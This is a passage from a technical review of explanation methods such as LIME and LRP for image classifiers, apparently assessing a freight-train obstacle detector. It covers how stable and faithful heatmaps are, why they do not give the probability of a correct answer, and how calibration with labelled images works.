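A narrower kernel makes the explanation more local but bases it on fewer copies. At a width of 0.05, a copy with 36 of its 60 superpixels on would get about 1,100 times the weight of a copy with 30 on. The result would then depend on a handful of copies and vary more between runs. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the choice of width can produce conflicting results between runs, and enlarging the sample to compensate takes time and energy.

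Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, studied three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, settings such as the number of samples and their closeness to the original case, and differences between the cases LIME explains. They used synthetic data, newsgroup posts and criminal-justice records, but no images. For tables of numbers, LIME draws new cases from a normal distribution around the original one, and its width controls how local the explanation is.

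In the main synthetic experiment, a decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and within each group three of eight features determined the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on these data, then ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group and recorded the three features it selected. The selection varied between runs, and in several groups LIME favoured the features that separate the groups over those that determine the label within the group. When they made the sampling distribution ten times narrower for one such case, LIME selected the correct local features much more often, an improvement that more runs at the original width would not have produced.

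The other two experiments are harder to interpret. For one newsgroup post, LIME repeatedly selected relevant words such as "crypto", but for another it selected uninformative ones. Zhang and colleagues count this as uncertainty in the explanations, but the classifier may have relied on uninformative words, as Ribeiro and colleagues had found a newsgroup classifier to do. For each of two cases in the criminal-justice records, LIME consistently selected the same five features over 50 runs, and Zhang and colleagues judged these explanations trustworthy. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because LIME had favoured the wrong features in the synthetic data.

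The numbers do not apply to camera images, because LIME samples images differently. Its results for images still depend on the settings, as the change from 0.65 to 0.60 in the fallen-tree example shows. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also proves that, for linear functions, badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features.

### Segmentation

LIME can score only superpixels, so the segmentation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Hiding individual regions cannot explain that behaviour, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. An obstacle detector that had learned to output "no obstacle" for any dark scene would pose the same problem.

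In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how segmentation affects LIME's explanations of a network that sorts scanned documents into 16 types. They ran LIME on the same pages with different segmentations and compared how it ranked the regions. A rank agreement of 1 means that all runs produced the same order.

| Segmentation | Rank agreement between runs | R² |
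|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels (more compact) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Agreement was better with fewer regions, since the regression then has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same sample. It also improved when Telnoff and colleagues increased the sample to as many as 8,000 copies, but more slowly for the finer segmentations. SLIC gave more consistent rankings than quickshift but a worse fit, so a certifier cannot infer one property from the other.

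The choice of segmentation also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw. Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to use these codes. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. A superpixel could merge a distant obstacle with track ballast in the same way.

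### Replacement colour

LIME switches a superpixel off by replacing its pixels, and the classifier's output can depend on the replacement as well as on what was removed. Sokol and Flach show this with an image of an Eskimo dog, in which they kept only the most important superpixel and covered the rest. When they covered each superpixel with its own average colour, the network still classified the image as "Eskimo dog" with 77% confidence. When they used black, it classified the image as "Siberian husky" with 59% confidence. Average colours preserve many of the edges between regions, which can be enough for the network to recognise the animal.

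Replacing a region with its average colour may also hide almost nothing. A grey boulder replaced by a patch of the same grey still looks much like a boulder, so its coefficient can be close to zero even if the detector relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui's limit formula likewise implies that when the replacement resembles the original, the output hardly changes, however many copies the program makes.

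Changing the colour does not always help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight rules for choosing it, including black, the image's average colour and the colours of neighbouring superpixels. None made the band-aid the most important superpixel in a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid".

Their own method, LILI, uses a second neural network to fill the gap with plausible scenery, and it did rank the band-aid first. However, the second network can restore the hidden object. On a photograph of rose hips, it reconstructed the fruit from traces left along the edge of the mask, so Lindl and colleagues widened the masks by a few pixels. An assessor who accepts such explanations also has to consider how the second network behaves on railway scenes.

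### Stabilised variants

The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the seed of its random number generator. Every run then produces the same heatmap, but that heatmap is no closer to the one LIME would converge to with more samples. A developer who reports stable explanations should therefore say whether the seed changed between runs.

More substantial remedies alter one of LIME's steps. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists more than forty variants. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit, and DSEG-LIME replaces superpixels with segments from a large pre-trained segmentation model. BayLIME combines the samples with prior knowledge in a Bayesian regression. Choosing a variant is difficult because half of them have no public code and many of the papers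 compare their variant only with the original LIME.

Bora and colleagues' variant, SLICE, is specific to images and has been checked independently. It resamples the altered copies 10,000 times and fits a regression to each resample. It drops any superpixel whose coefficient changes sign between resamples, then repeats the process with the rest. SLICE also blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out, and chooses the blur strength that gives the best linear fit, measured by R² adjusted for the number of superpixels. On 100 photographs and two networks, with 20 runs each, its explanations were much more consistent than those of LIME or BayLIME.

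Both of SLICE's steps have drawbacks. If a region supports "obstacle" in one context and opposes it in another, its average effect may be near zero, and SLICE would then discard it as unstable even though the classifier uses it. A weak blur can make the linear fit easier because it barely changes the output, but the coefficients then describe the effect of blurring a region, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

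Bora and colleagues also reported that SLICE reflects the classifier more faithfully than LIME does. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on three photograph collections in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent but disputed that it is more faithful, partly because LIME's highlighted regions often overlapped more with the objects in the pictures than SLICE's did. That overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks rely on the objects, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues' measure for LRP depends on the same assumption.

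Lindl and colleagues also found that the more stable method did not score better on quality. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how closely the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.889 and LILI 0.852. They measured quality by cropping each photograph to the region that the explanation marked as important and checking how well the network still recognised it, with smaller crops scoring better. LILI did slightly better, at −1.73 against LIME's −1.63, where lower is better. LIME was more repeatable partly because it always paints a given superpixel the same colour, even when that colour fails to hide the object.

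## Why a heatmap is not a probability of being right, and what labelled data can add

LRP and LIME use a classifier and an image, but not the image's true label, which determines whether the classifier's answer is correct. A probability of being correct therefore requires information about how often images of a given kind carry each label. Making a heatmap more stable or more exact does not supply that information.

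### One detector on two railway lines

Suppose the freight train's camera often records a dark patch between the rails. The patch may be an oil stain or a rock, but at long range both produce identical images only a few pixels wide. The detector outputs "no obstacle" every time. On line A, 990 of every 1,000 such patches are stains, so the detector is right 99% of the time. Line B runs below a crumbling cliff, and only 600 of every 1,000 patches there are stains, so the same detector is right 60% of the time.

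The detector has the same weights and receives the same pixels on both lines, so LRP produces the same heatmaps on both. LIME's heatmaps also match if both runs use the same random seed.

Any rule that converts a heatmap into a probability that the classification is correct will have the same average over 1,000 patches on both lines, because the heatmaps match. But calibrated probabilities average to the accuracy, which is 0.99 on line A and 0.60 on line B, so no such rule can be calibrated on both. A rule that assigns 0.99 to every patch is calibrated on line A, but on line B it would lead the operator to expect 10 rocks per 1,000 patches when there are 400.

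The same reasoning applies to every other number that depends only on the classifier and the image, including the softmax value and the outputs of hidden neurons. The problem arises whenever a rule gives real stains and rocks similar values and the ratio of stains to rocks changes, even if their images do not match pixel for pixel.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found it in OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. Normal eyes made up 47% of the training scans and eyes with deposits called drusen made up 8%, but each of the four classes made up a quarter of the test scans. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each test scan, such as a slight blur, and computed a consistency score between 0 and 1. The score is high when the answer and its softmax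 value barely change.

The consistency score, like a heatmap, uses no labels. Seven networks averaged 0.93 to 0.95 on it but classified only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly. Correcting for the changed proportions closed about 40% of the gap, so label shift was only part of the cause.

### Equal softmax values, different heatmaps

The total relevance LRP distributes can change even when the softmax value does not. Suppose the detector gives a score of 5 for "obstacle" and 3 for "no obstacle". The softmax value for "obstacle" is then 0.88. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 105 and 103 also give 0.88. Under exact conservation, LRP distributes 5 units of relevance in the first case and 105 in the second.

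If the extra 100 comes from a constant bias, the basic rule assigns it to the bias and the pixels keep their old values. But a developer could instead add 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both scores. The softmax values, answers and errors would stay the same for every image. If that pixel shows sky and has a brightness of 1, the basic rule would now assign it 100 of the 105 units.

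*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) states the general result that adding the same function of the image to all class scores leaves the softmax values and the training loss unchanged but can change the slopes of the scores in any way. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to make Grad-CAM, another attribution method, mislocate a soccer ball in a photograph, and extends the concern to LRP. The discrepancy can also arise unintentionally. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different pre-softmax slopes.

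For a two-class detector, a simple fix is to run LRP on the difference between the two scores. The corner pixel's two contributions then cancel, and the total is 2 in both cases. However, 2 is also the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12, the ratio of the two softmax values. This total is therefore the softmax value on a different scale, and it needs calibrating just as much.

Classifiers with many classes have a further problem. In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) point out that LRP's designers had two-class classifiers in mind, for which a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. Training with many classes only requires the correct class to score highest, so a network may be most uncertain when the score is well above zero.

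### Tidy heatmaps for wrong answers

LIME does not guarantee that wrong answers will produce odd-looking heatmaps, since its coefficients for the fallen tree would be the same if the "tree" were a shadow. The evidence from real networks on whether wrong answers produce such heatmaps is mixed.

*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. The network misclassified 88 test images. Its developers drew Grad-CAM heatmaps of misclassified images for both the true species and the predicted one, and both heatmaps highlighted the same patch of bark. The network was using the right part of the picture but confused one species with another. Its softmax value for the wrong species averaged only 0.55 over the 88 errors, which gives more reason to doubt the predictions than the heatmaps do.

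Brain scans gave the opposite result. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that when two networks misclassified a scan, the highlighted area tended to scatter across the image or shift away from the tumour. But those scans also had high predictive entropy, meaning the networks spread their probability over several classes. The system already used entropy, a simpler measure, to set doubtful scans aside, so the heatmaps mostly flagged cases it had already identified.

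Correct answers can also have messy heatmaps. *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network* (2020) shows LRP heatmaps of handwritten digits that a network classified correctly. In some heatmaps, a few isolated pixels dominate, and it is hard to tell which region mattered.

Heatmaps may mainly affect how people feel about a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who saw heatmap-style pictures rated a system as more predictable than participants who saw bar charts did, but were no better at predicting what it would do. An assessor who finds a set of heatmaps reassuring learns little about the error rate from that reaction.

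### How labelled images turn a heatmap into a probability

The argument from the two railway lines seems to prove too much. It applies equally to softmax values, yet engineers calibrate those with labelled images and find the results useful. They can do the same with any number taken from a heatmap:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the share of positive relevance that falls between the rails.
2. Compute it for labelled images that played no part in training.
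3. Group the images by the value of the statistic, and count the correct answers in each group.
4. For a new image, compute the statistic and report the share of correct answers in its group.

For the imaginary test of 1,000 images, 909 of which the detector classified correctly, the counts might be these:

| Share of positive relevance between the rails | Images | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
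| below 0.3 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
| above 0.6 | 500 | 489 | 0.98 |

This procedure, called histogram binning, gives a new image with 70% of its positive relevance between the rails a probability of 0.98. That probability is calibrated for images like those in the test. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, list two alternatives that also need held-out data: Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, and isotonic regression, which fits steps that never go down.

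The information about correctness comes from the labels. If the testers replaced them with labels from a more dangerous line, the first two columns would stay the same and the last two would change. Even a worthless statistic can be calibrated in this way. Grouping the images by the last digit of their file numbers would give about 0.91 in every group, and a system that reported 0.91 for every image would be well calibrated. The heatmap contributes by separating images on which the detector is right 75% of the time from images on which it is right 98% of the time.

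Researchers usually measure this separation by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC is 0.76 for the heatmap statistic in the table above and 0.79 for the softmax value in the earlier table, which grouped the same 1,000 images. In this invented example, the heatmap statistic is calibrated but slightly worse at finding errors than the softmax value, which the detector produces anyway.

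AUROC also depends on which end of the scale counts as trustworthy. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives an example in which reversing the order of the groups changes the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.17. A higher softmax value is meant to indicate a more reliable answer, but for a heatmap statistic the developer may need labelled images to learn whether high or low values indicate reliability. For example, if a detector's false alarms came mostly from shadows between the rails, a high share of relevance there would suggest that a detection is less reliable.

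Labelled data serve the same purpose in more elaborate scores. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) uses a score called PaRCE, the product of the highest softmax value and an estimated probability that the image resembles the training data. A second network produces that estimate by trying to reconstruct the image. The method then calibrates the product on held-out images from the training domain so that it reflects the classifier's accuracy.

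### When a second number improves on the softmax value

A heatmap statistic that predicts correctness less well than the softmax value could still improve the prediction when the two are combined. To check, testers can take the 700 images with a softmax value of about 0.99 and group them by the heatmap statistic. If the share correct is 0.97 in every group, the statistic adds nothing. If it is 0.99 in one group and 0.90 in another, the statistic helps identify which images the classifier is more likely to get wrong among those with similar softmax values.

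The softmax step discards most of what a network has computed, which leaves room for such an improvement. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calculates that, for a vision transformer with 768 internal features, the highest softmax value is insensitive to small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions. But it also notes that scores built from those features to detect unfamiliar images are consistently worse than the softmax value at finding misclassifications. Some of the discarded information helps only when combined with the softmax value. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), which uses concepts people can understand to find errors, also cites evidence that the highest softmax value remains the best confidence score across many datasets and types of network.

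Kalita and Singh worked out when a consistency score can help find a classifier's errors. It adds information only if the classifier's outputs tend to change differently for correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same class scores when someone alters those images. Otherwise, no combination of consistency and class scores can find errors better than the best use of the class scores alone. The same reasoning applies to LIME, because LIME calculates its coefficients from the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image. It also applies to LRP, except that the condition is whether correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same class scores tend to have different heatmaps.

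They then measured the effect in 201 evaluations. These are the AUROC values for finding errors with four convolutional networks, averaged over three runs each. Label stability is the share of the six altered copies that keep the original answer, and the consistency score combines it with the change in softmax value:

| Score | CIFAR-10 photographs | STL-10 photographs | Intel scenes | Retinal scans | All |
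|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Label stability alone | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |

The consistency score did worse on all four collections and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It also did worse on average for vision transformers and for networks trained from scratch on the task, although for the latter the gap narrowed to 0.016. Certifiers worry most about confident errors, and label stability was almost no better than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.508 among answers with a softmax value of at least 0.90. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used the class scores changed the AUROC by 0.001.

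Consistency did help when something had distorted the softmax value. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to force a wrong answer, often with high confidence. For the weakest attack Kalita and Singh tried, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The softmax value scored 0.37, which is worse than chance because the attacked images tended to have the higher values. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though far fewer attacks then succeeded. Consistency also improved error detection in noisy photographs, but not in photographs with kinds of corruption that were absent from the data used to fit the combined score.

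Averaging the outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies did beat the softmax value, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the networks trained from scratch. Averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements adds a noisier version of information the softmax value already contains.

Kalita and Singh also derived a guarantee that needs no labels. They measure how far the class scores move on unlabelled images and use the results to set a threshold. If the gap between a new image's top two scores exceeds the threshold, the image receives a certificate that none of the six changes will alter the answer. The user sets the maximum chance that an image is certified and its answer changes anyway, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the unlabelled ones. It also covers only whether the answer is stable,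 not whether it is correct, so the detector on line B could receive a certificate for every rock it missed.

### Confidence from attributions

Jha and colleagues made the most direct attempt to turn attributions into a confidence value. Their attribution-based confidence, published in 2019, resembles LIME in reverse. LIME alters an image to find out which parts matter, while this method uses an existing attribution to decide which parts to alter. It has four steps:

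1. Compute an attribution for every pixel.
2. Divide each attribution by the pixel's value, and give pixels with a large ratio a high probability of alteration.
3. Make many copies, replacing the chosen pixels with a baseline value, usually black.
4. Report the share of copies for which the classifier gives its original answer.

If the network gives the same answer for 870 of 1,000 copies, the confidence is 0.87. The method is appealing because random changes to a large image mostly hit pixels that don't matter. Jha and colleagues observed that when a banana sticker caused a network to misclassify a photograph of a boat, removing the 4% of pixels with the highest attribution often restored the correct answer. Removing the same share of pixels from an unaltered photograph did not change the network's answer.

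The method needs no training or calibration data, which they present as an advantage. Without such data, though, there is no basis for reading a confidence of 0.87 as an 87% chance of being correct. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier on digits, letters and pictures of clothing. The confidence exceeded 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 26% of the letters and 19% of the clothing. Confidence was lower for the letters and clothing, as it should be, and it also fell along with accuracy as they rotated the digits. But every answer a digit classifier gives for a picture of clothing is wrong, including the 19% that received a confidence above 0.85.

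Missed obstacles could be even harder for this method. When the detector wrongly outputs "no obstacle", blackening the pixels that support that output may never make it detect the obstacle. Nearly every copy would then keep the wrong output, and the confidence would be close to 1. The sticker example works because the error depends on a small feature that the method can remove. But a detector can also miss a rock because it failed to pick up any of the rock's features.

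NeurIPS published the referees' reports on *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019). One referee asked Jha and colleagues to compare their method with calibrated probabilities and to report an AUROC for detecting misclassified images. They added a comparison with Platt scaling, but the referee still wasn't convinced that their method did better, and pointed out that most developers have held-out data anyway. The paper's graphs show the distribution of confidence values over each collection of images, which is not enough to determine how well those values separate right answers from wrong ones.

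The referee also questioned the theory. The derivation drops a second-derivative term so that it can treat a pixel's attribution divided by its value as the local sensitivity of the score. But integrated gradients, the paper's main attribution method, was designed partly to give credit to pixels whose local slope is zero. The referee thought the method could work without the theorem, provided the attributions were good. Another objection was that black pixels receive no attribution with a black baseline, as with LRP's basic rule.

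*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a safety case could use such a score as a monitor that detects when the network is unsure. The developer would have to justify the assumption that the attributions accurately represent each input's contribution. The templates also call for a separate monitor to check that the system is still in a suitable environment. Using the score as a monitor is sensible because a monitor can be useful without producing a calibrated probability. The safety case would still need tests on labelled data to measure how many errors the monitor catches.

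### Heatmap quality as a sign of accuracy

Samek and colleagues asked whether heatmaps could be used to assess a whole network's performance without labels. They compared heatmaps by two kinds of measure, but used only one kind in this experiment.

The first measure was complexity. A heatmap with a few clear regions has lower entropy and compresses to a smaller image file than a speckled one. On three photograph collections, LRP's heatmaps were less complex than those of two older methods for almost every image. This result compares explanation methods applied to the same networks, so it gives no evidence that a network is more often right when its heatmaps are simple.

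The second measure was AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. Samek and colleagues replaced regions of an image with random values, starting with the most relevant regions, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. A larger average fall gives a higher AOPC. They calculated AOPC at several stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They suggest that a well-trained network relies on image structures that are easy to destroy, while a poorly trained one relies on overall image statistics.

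They call this "first evidence" and suggest that AOPC could help to assess performance, at least among networks of the same design. The experiment did not compare AOPC with the average softmax value, which also needs no labels, or test a network after a change of domain. It compared versions of one network rather than answers to different images, so it does not show which answers to trust. It also did not convert AOPC into an accuracy figure. To do that for the freight train, a developer would need labelled images to measure accuracy at several values of AOPC, and would then have to show that the relationship still held on the intended lines, since AOPC would be identical on lines A and B.

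### Bayesian LRP and BayLIME

Two methods attach a measure of uncertainty to the explanation itself. Neither measures the chance of a wrong answer, although their names suggest that they do.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian LRP, which applies LRP to a Bayesian neural network, a network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The simplest approximation to such a network is Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of a trained network's neurons each time it processes an image. Bykov and colleagues drew 100 variants of the network for each image, ran LRP on each, and sorted the relevance values of each pixel. If the value at the 5th percentile is positive, the pixel counted in favour of the class in about 95% or more of the variants.

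In a photograph that a network classified as "castle", ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost. In the 5th-percentile heatmap, the lamppost's relevance became negative, while the castle's stayed positive. Bykov and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs by removing the most relevant pixels first. The class score fell faster with the 5th-percentile heatmap than with ordinary LRP, particularly over the first 12% of pixels removed.

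This is evidence that the cautious heatmap identifies influential pixels better. Neither experiment measured whether uncertain heatmaps occur more often with wrong answers, so there is no AUROC to compare with that of the softmax value, no calibration against labels and no test after a change of domain. All 100 variants come from the same training data and can make the same mistake. If every variant treats a distant rock as a stain, the heatmap for "no obstacle" will have narrow percentiles and the answer will still be wrong. A developer who has run 100 variants can also measure how much their class scores disagree, which takes less computing than making 100 heatmaps and relates more directly to the answer.

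Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, start from a prior estimate of each LIME coefficient and update it with the classifier's outputs on altered copies. For a single standardised feature, the result is

μₙ = (λμ₀ + αwnβ) / (λ + αwn)

Here μ₀ is the prior estimate, β is the estimate from the new copies alone, n is the number of copies and w is the weight of each copy. λ sets how much the prior counts, and α sets how much the new copies count. If both count equally, a prior of 0.25 and a new estimate of 0.65 give a combined estimate of 0.45. The prior might come from another attribution method, from explanations of similar images or from a tool that searches the network for faults.

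The denominator, λ + αwn, is the precision of the result. A larger λ makes the stated uncertainty smaller even if the prior is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanation "consistently and robustly bad". The formula does not include the image's true label, because the regression is fitted to the classifier's output. A coefficient with a narrow interval therefore describes how the classifier behaves around an image it may have misclassified.

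Zhao and colleagues tested whether BayLIME gives more consistent explanations than LIME, depends less on the kernel width and reflects the classifier better. One experiment used two traffic-sign networks with a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained them to misclassify any sign bearing a small pattern. BayLIME's highlighted area overlapped the pattern slightly better than LIME's did, scoring 0.406 against 0.385 for one network and 0.637 against 0.599 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Highlighting the pattern helps an engineer investigate a known error, but Zhao and colleagues did not use BayLIME to discover the errors or test whether it could predict them.

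### Heatmaps as a warning while driving

Research on self-driving cars has tested heatmaps more directly as predictors of failure. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) report preliminary results from a second network trained to predict a steering network's error from its heatmap. As in calibration, the second network learns from cases where the size of the error is known.

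*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reported the strongest results. The system converts a steering network's heatmaps into a confidence score in several ways, such as averaging the heat over the picture or measuring how badly a second network, trained on heatmaps from normal driving, reconstructs the heatmap. An unusual heatmap suggests unusual conditions, and the system raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In a driving simulator, it predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds in advance. The failures were caused by bad weather, poor light and faults that the researchers had planted in the network. ThirdEye outperformed an earlier system that used only the camera images.

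These results show that heatmaps can contain useful information about coming failures, even after conditions change. A steering network outputs an angle rather than classes, so there was no softmax value to compare with the heatmaps. The natural comparison is with other measures of the network's uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with two of these, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on more than 70 simulations containing over 250 failures. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty.

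Both detected more failures than ThirdEye and the camera-only system, with gains of 6% to 15%. The ensemble caught most failures without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ThirdEye, describe heatmap scores as "only a proxy of the true uncertainty". They add that computing heatmaps during a journey takes considerable time. The comparison used the simulator and failures from the original ThirdEye work, so an unfamiliar test environment cannot explain ThirdEye's lower score.

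None of these alarms gives a probability of failure. ThirdEye sets its threshold from normal driving, so the threshold controls how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. The researchers could report that the alarm caught 98% of failures only because the simulator recorded when the car left the road. To find what share of missed obstacles an alarm catches, a railway operator would need a record of real or staged obstacles on the intended lines, including those the detector missed.

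## Whether the heatmap reports what the classifier used

Suppose the developer of the freight train's detector argues that the detector recognises obstacles by their own appearance, and submits 500 heatmaps as evidence. The argument needs no probabilities, but it fails unless the heatmaps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computed. They also have to be stable, because a heatmap that changes when the image barely does is weak support for a claim about the detector.

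An assessor cannot judge a heatmap's faithfulness by eye. Samek and colleagues show three heatmaps of a handwritten 3, one of which covers the whole digit. That heatmap looks sensible but does not explain why the network answered 3 and not 8 or 9. The evidence for a 3 over an 8 or 9 is the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left.

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove the pixels the heatmap marks as important, scramble the network's weights, or set up a task where they know what determines the answer.

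### Removing pixels in order of relevance

The AOPC measure described above is based on the removal test. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score should fall quickly when the tester removes the most relevant regions first and slowly when the tester removes them last.

LRP has done well on this test for a decade. In Samek and colleagues' original comparison, it beat two older methods on three photograph collections. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) replaced image patches with blurred versions and found that several LRP variants clearly beat integrated gradients and two simpler gradient-based methods. LIME's record is less clear, as the dispute over SLICE showed.

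A known flaw of the test is that an image with patches missing is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the patch mattered. The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for VMamba, a recent family of vision networks, handles this sensibly. Its developers chose average-colour replacement in advance, ran the test on 1,000 images they had not used for tuning, then repeated it with blurred replacements.

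A more drastic remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images, so that they resemble its training data. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites a study that did this and found that two popular attribution methods were worse at identifying important pixels than random selection. But retraining produces a different network from the one the assessor has to judge.

### Randomising the weights

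A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decision should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer at a time, until the whole network is random.
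4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

A variant randomises only one layer. The same study also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that most methods produced much the same heatmap for a handwritten 0 whether the network had learned from true or shuffled labels, and that only two methods fully passed the study's checks.

Sixt and colleagues applied the weight test to LRP on 200 images, measuring similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. On VGG-16, the index for heatmaps made with the positive-only rule stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. In a simpler check, they kept the network unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the true one. The index was again very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that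 passed.

### Why some LRP rules lose the later layers

The cause is arithmetic, and a small example shows it. Suppose an explanation of "obstacle" starts with all its relevance on neuron A, and an explanation of "no obstacle" starts with all of it on neuron B. The positive-only rule passes 60% of A's relevance to the left-hand neuron in the layer below and 40% to the right-hand one. It divides B's relevance 30 to 70. If every lower layer uses the same proportions, the left-hand neuron's share changes like this:

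| Layers passed | Share when explaining "obstacle" | Share when explaining "no obstacle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.428 |

After five layers the two explanations are almost the same. Every layer mixes the shares, and no layer can undo the mixing without negative values. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose output has the same proportions for any input. The layers near the output then affect only the overall scale of the heatmap, although they make the final decision.

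Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, propagated it down, and calculated the cosine similarity between the results of different random starts, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Every LRP rule they tested except the basic one reached 0.99 or more on at least one network. For the positive-only rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on a six-layer network.

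The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converges too. Higher values reduce convergence but give noisy heatmaps. The composite recommended by Kohlbrenner and colleagues partly helps because it uses a rule that keeps negative values in the fully connected layers. On VGG-16, this allowed those layers to strengthen or weaken whole areas of the heatmap, but not to change the detail within an area. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

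For the train, a composite heatmap from a network like VGG-16 might therefore show that the track mattered more than the embankment, but it would be poor evidence that the detector used the outline of a rock.

LIME avoids this problem because it does not propagate relevance back through the network, but its heatmap still cannot change completely when the weights do. The segmentation algorithm uses only the image, so the superpixel outlines stay the same and will raise a similarity index.

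### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, accept that a good explanation should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the heatmap changes.

Part of the objection is that a method that outputs television static gets an excellent score, because two independent pictures of static have a structural similarity near zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches are not negatively correlated, uncorrelated ones have the lowest expected structural similarity. Slope-based heatmaps are noisy in deep networks, which partly explains why they pass.

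They also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure after the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the layers above can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly alter the output. On a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

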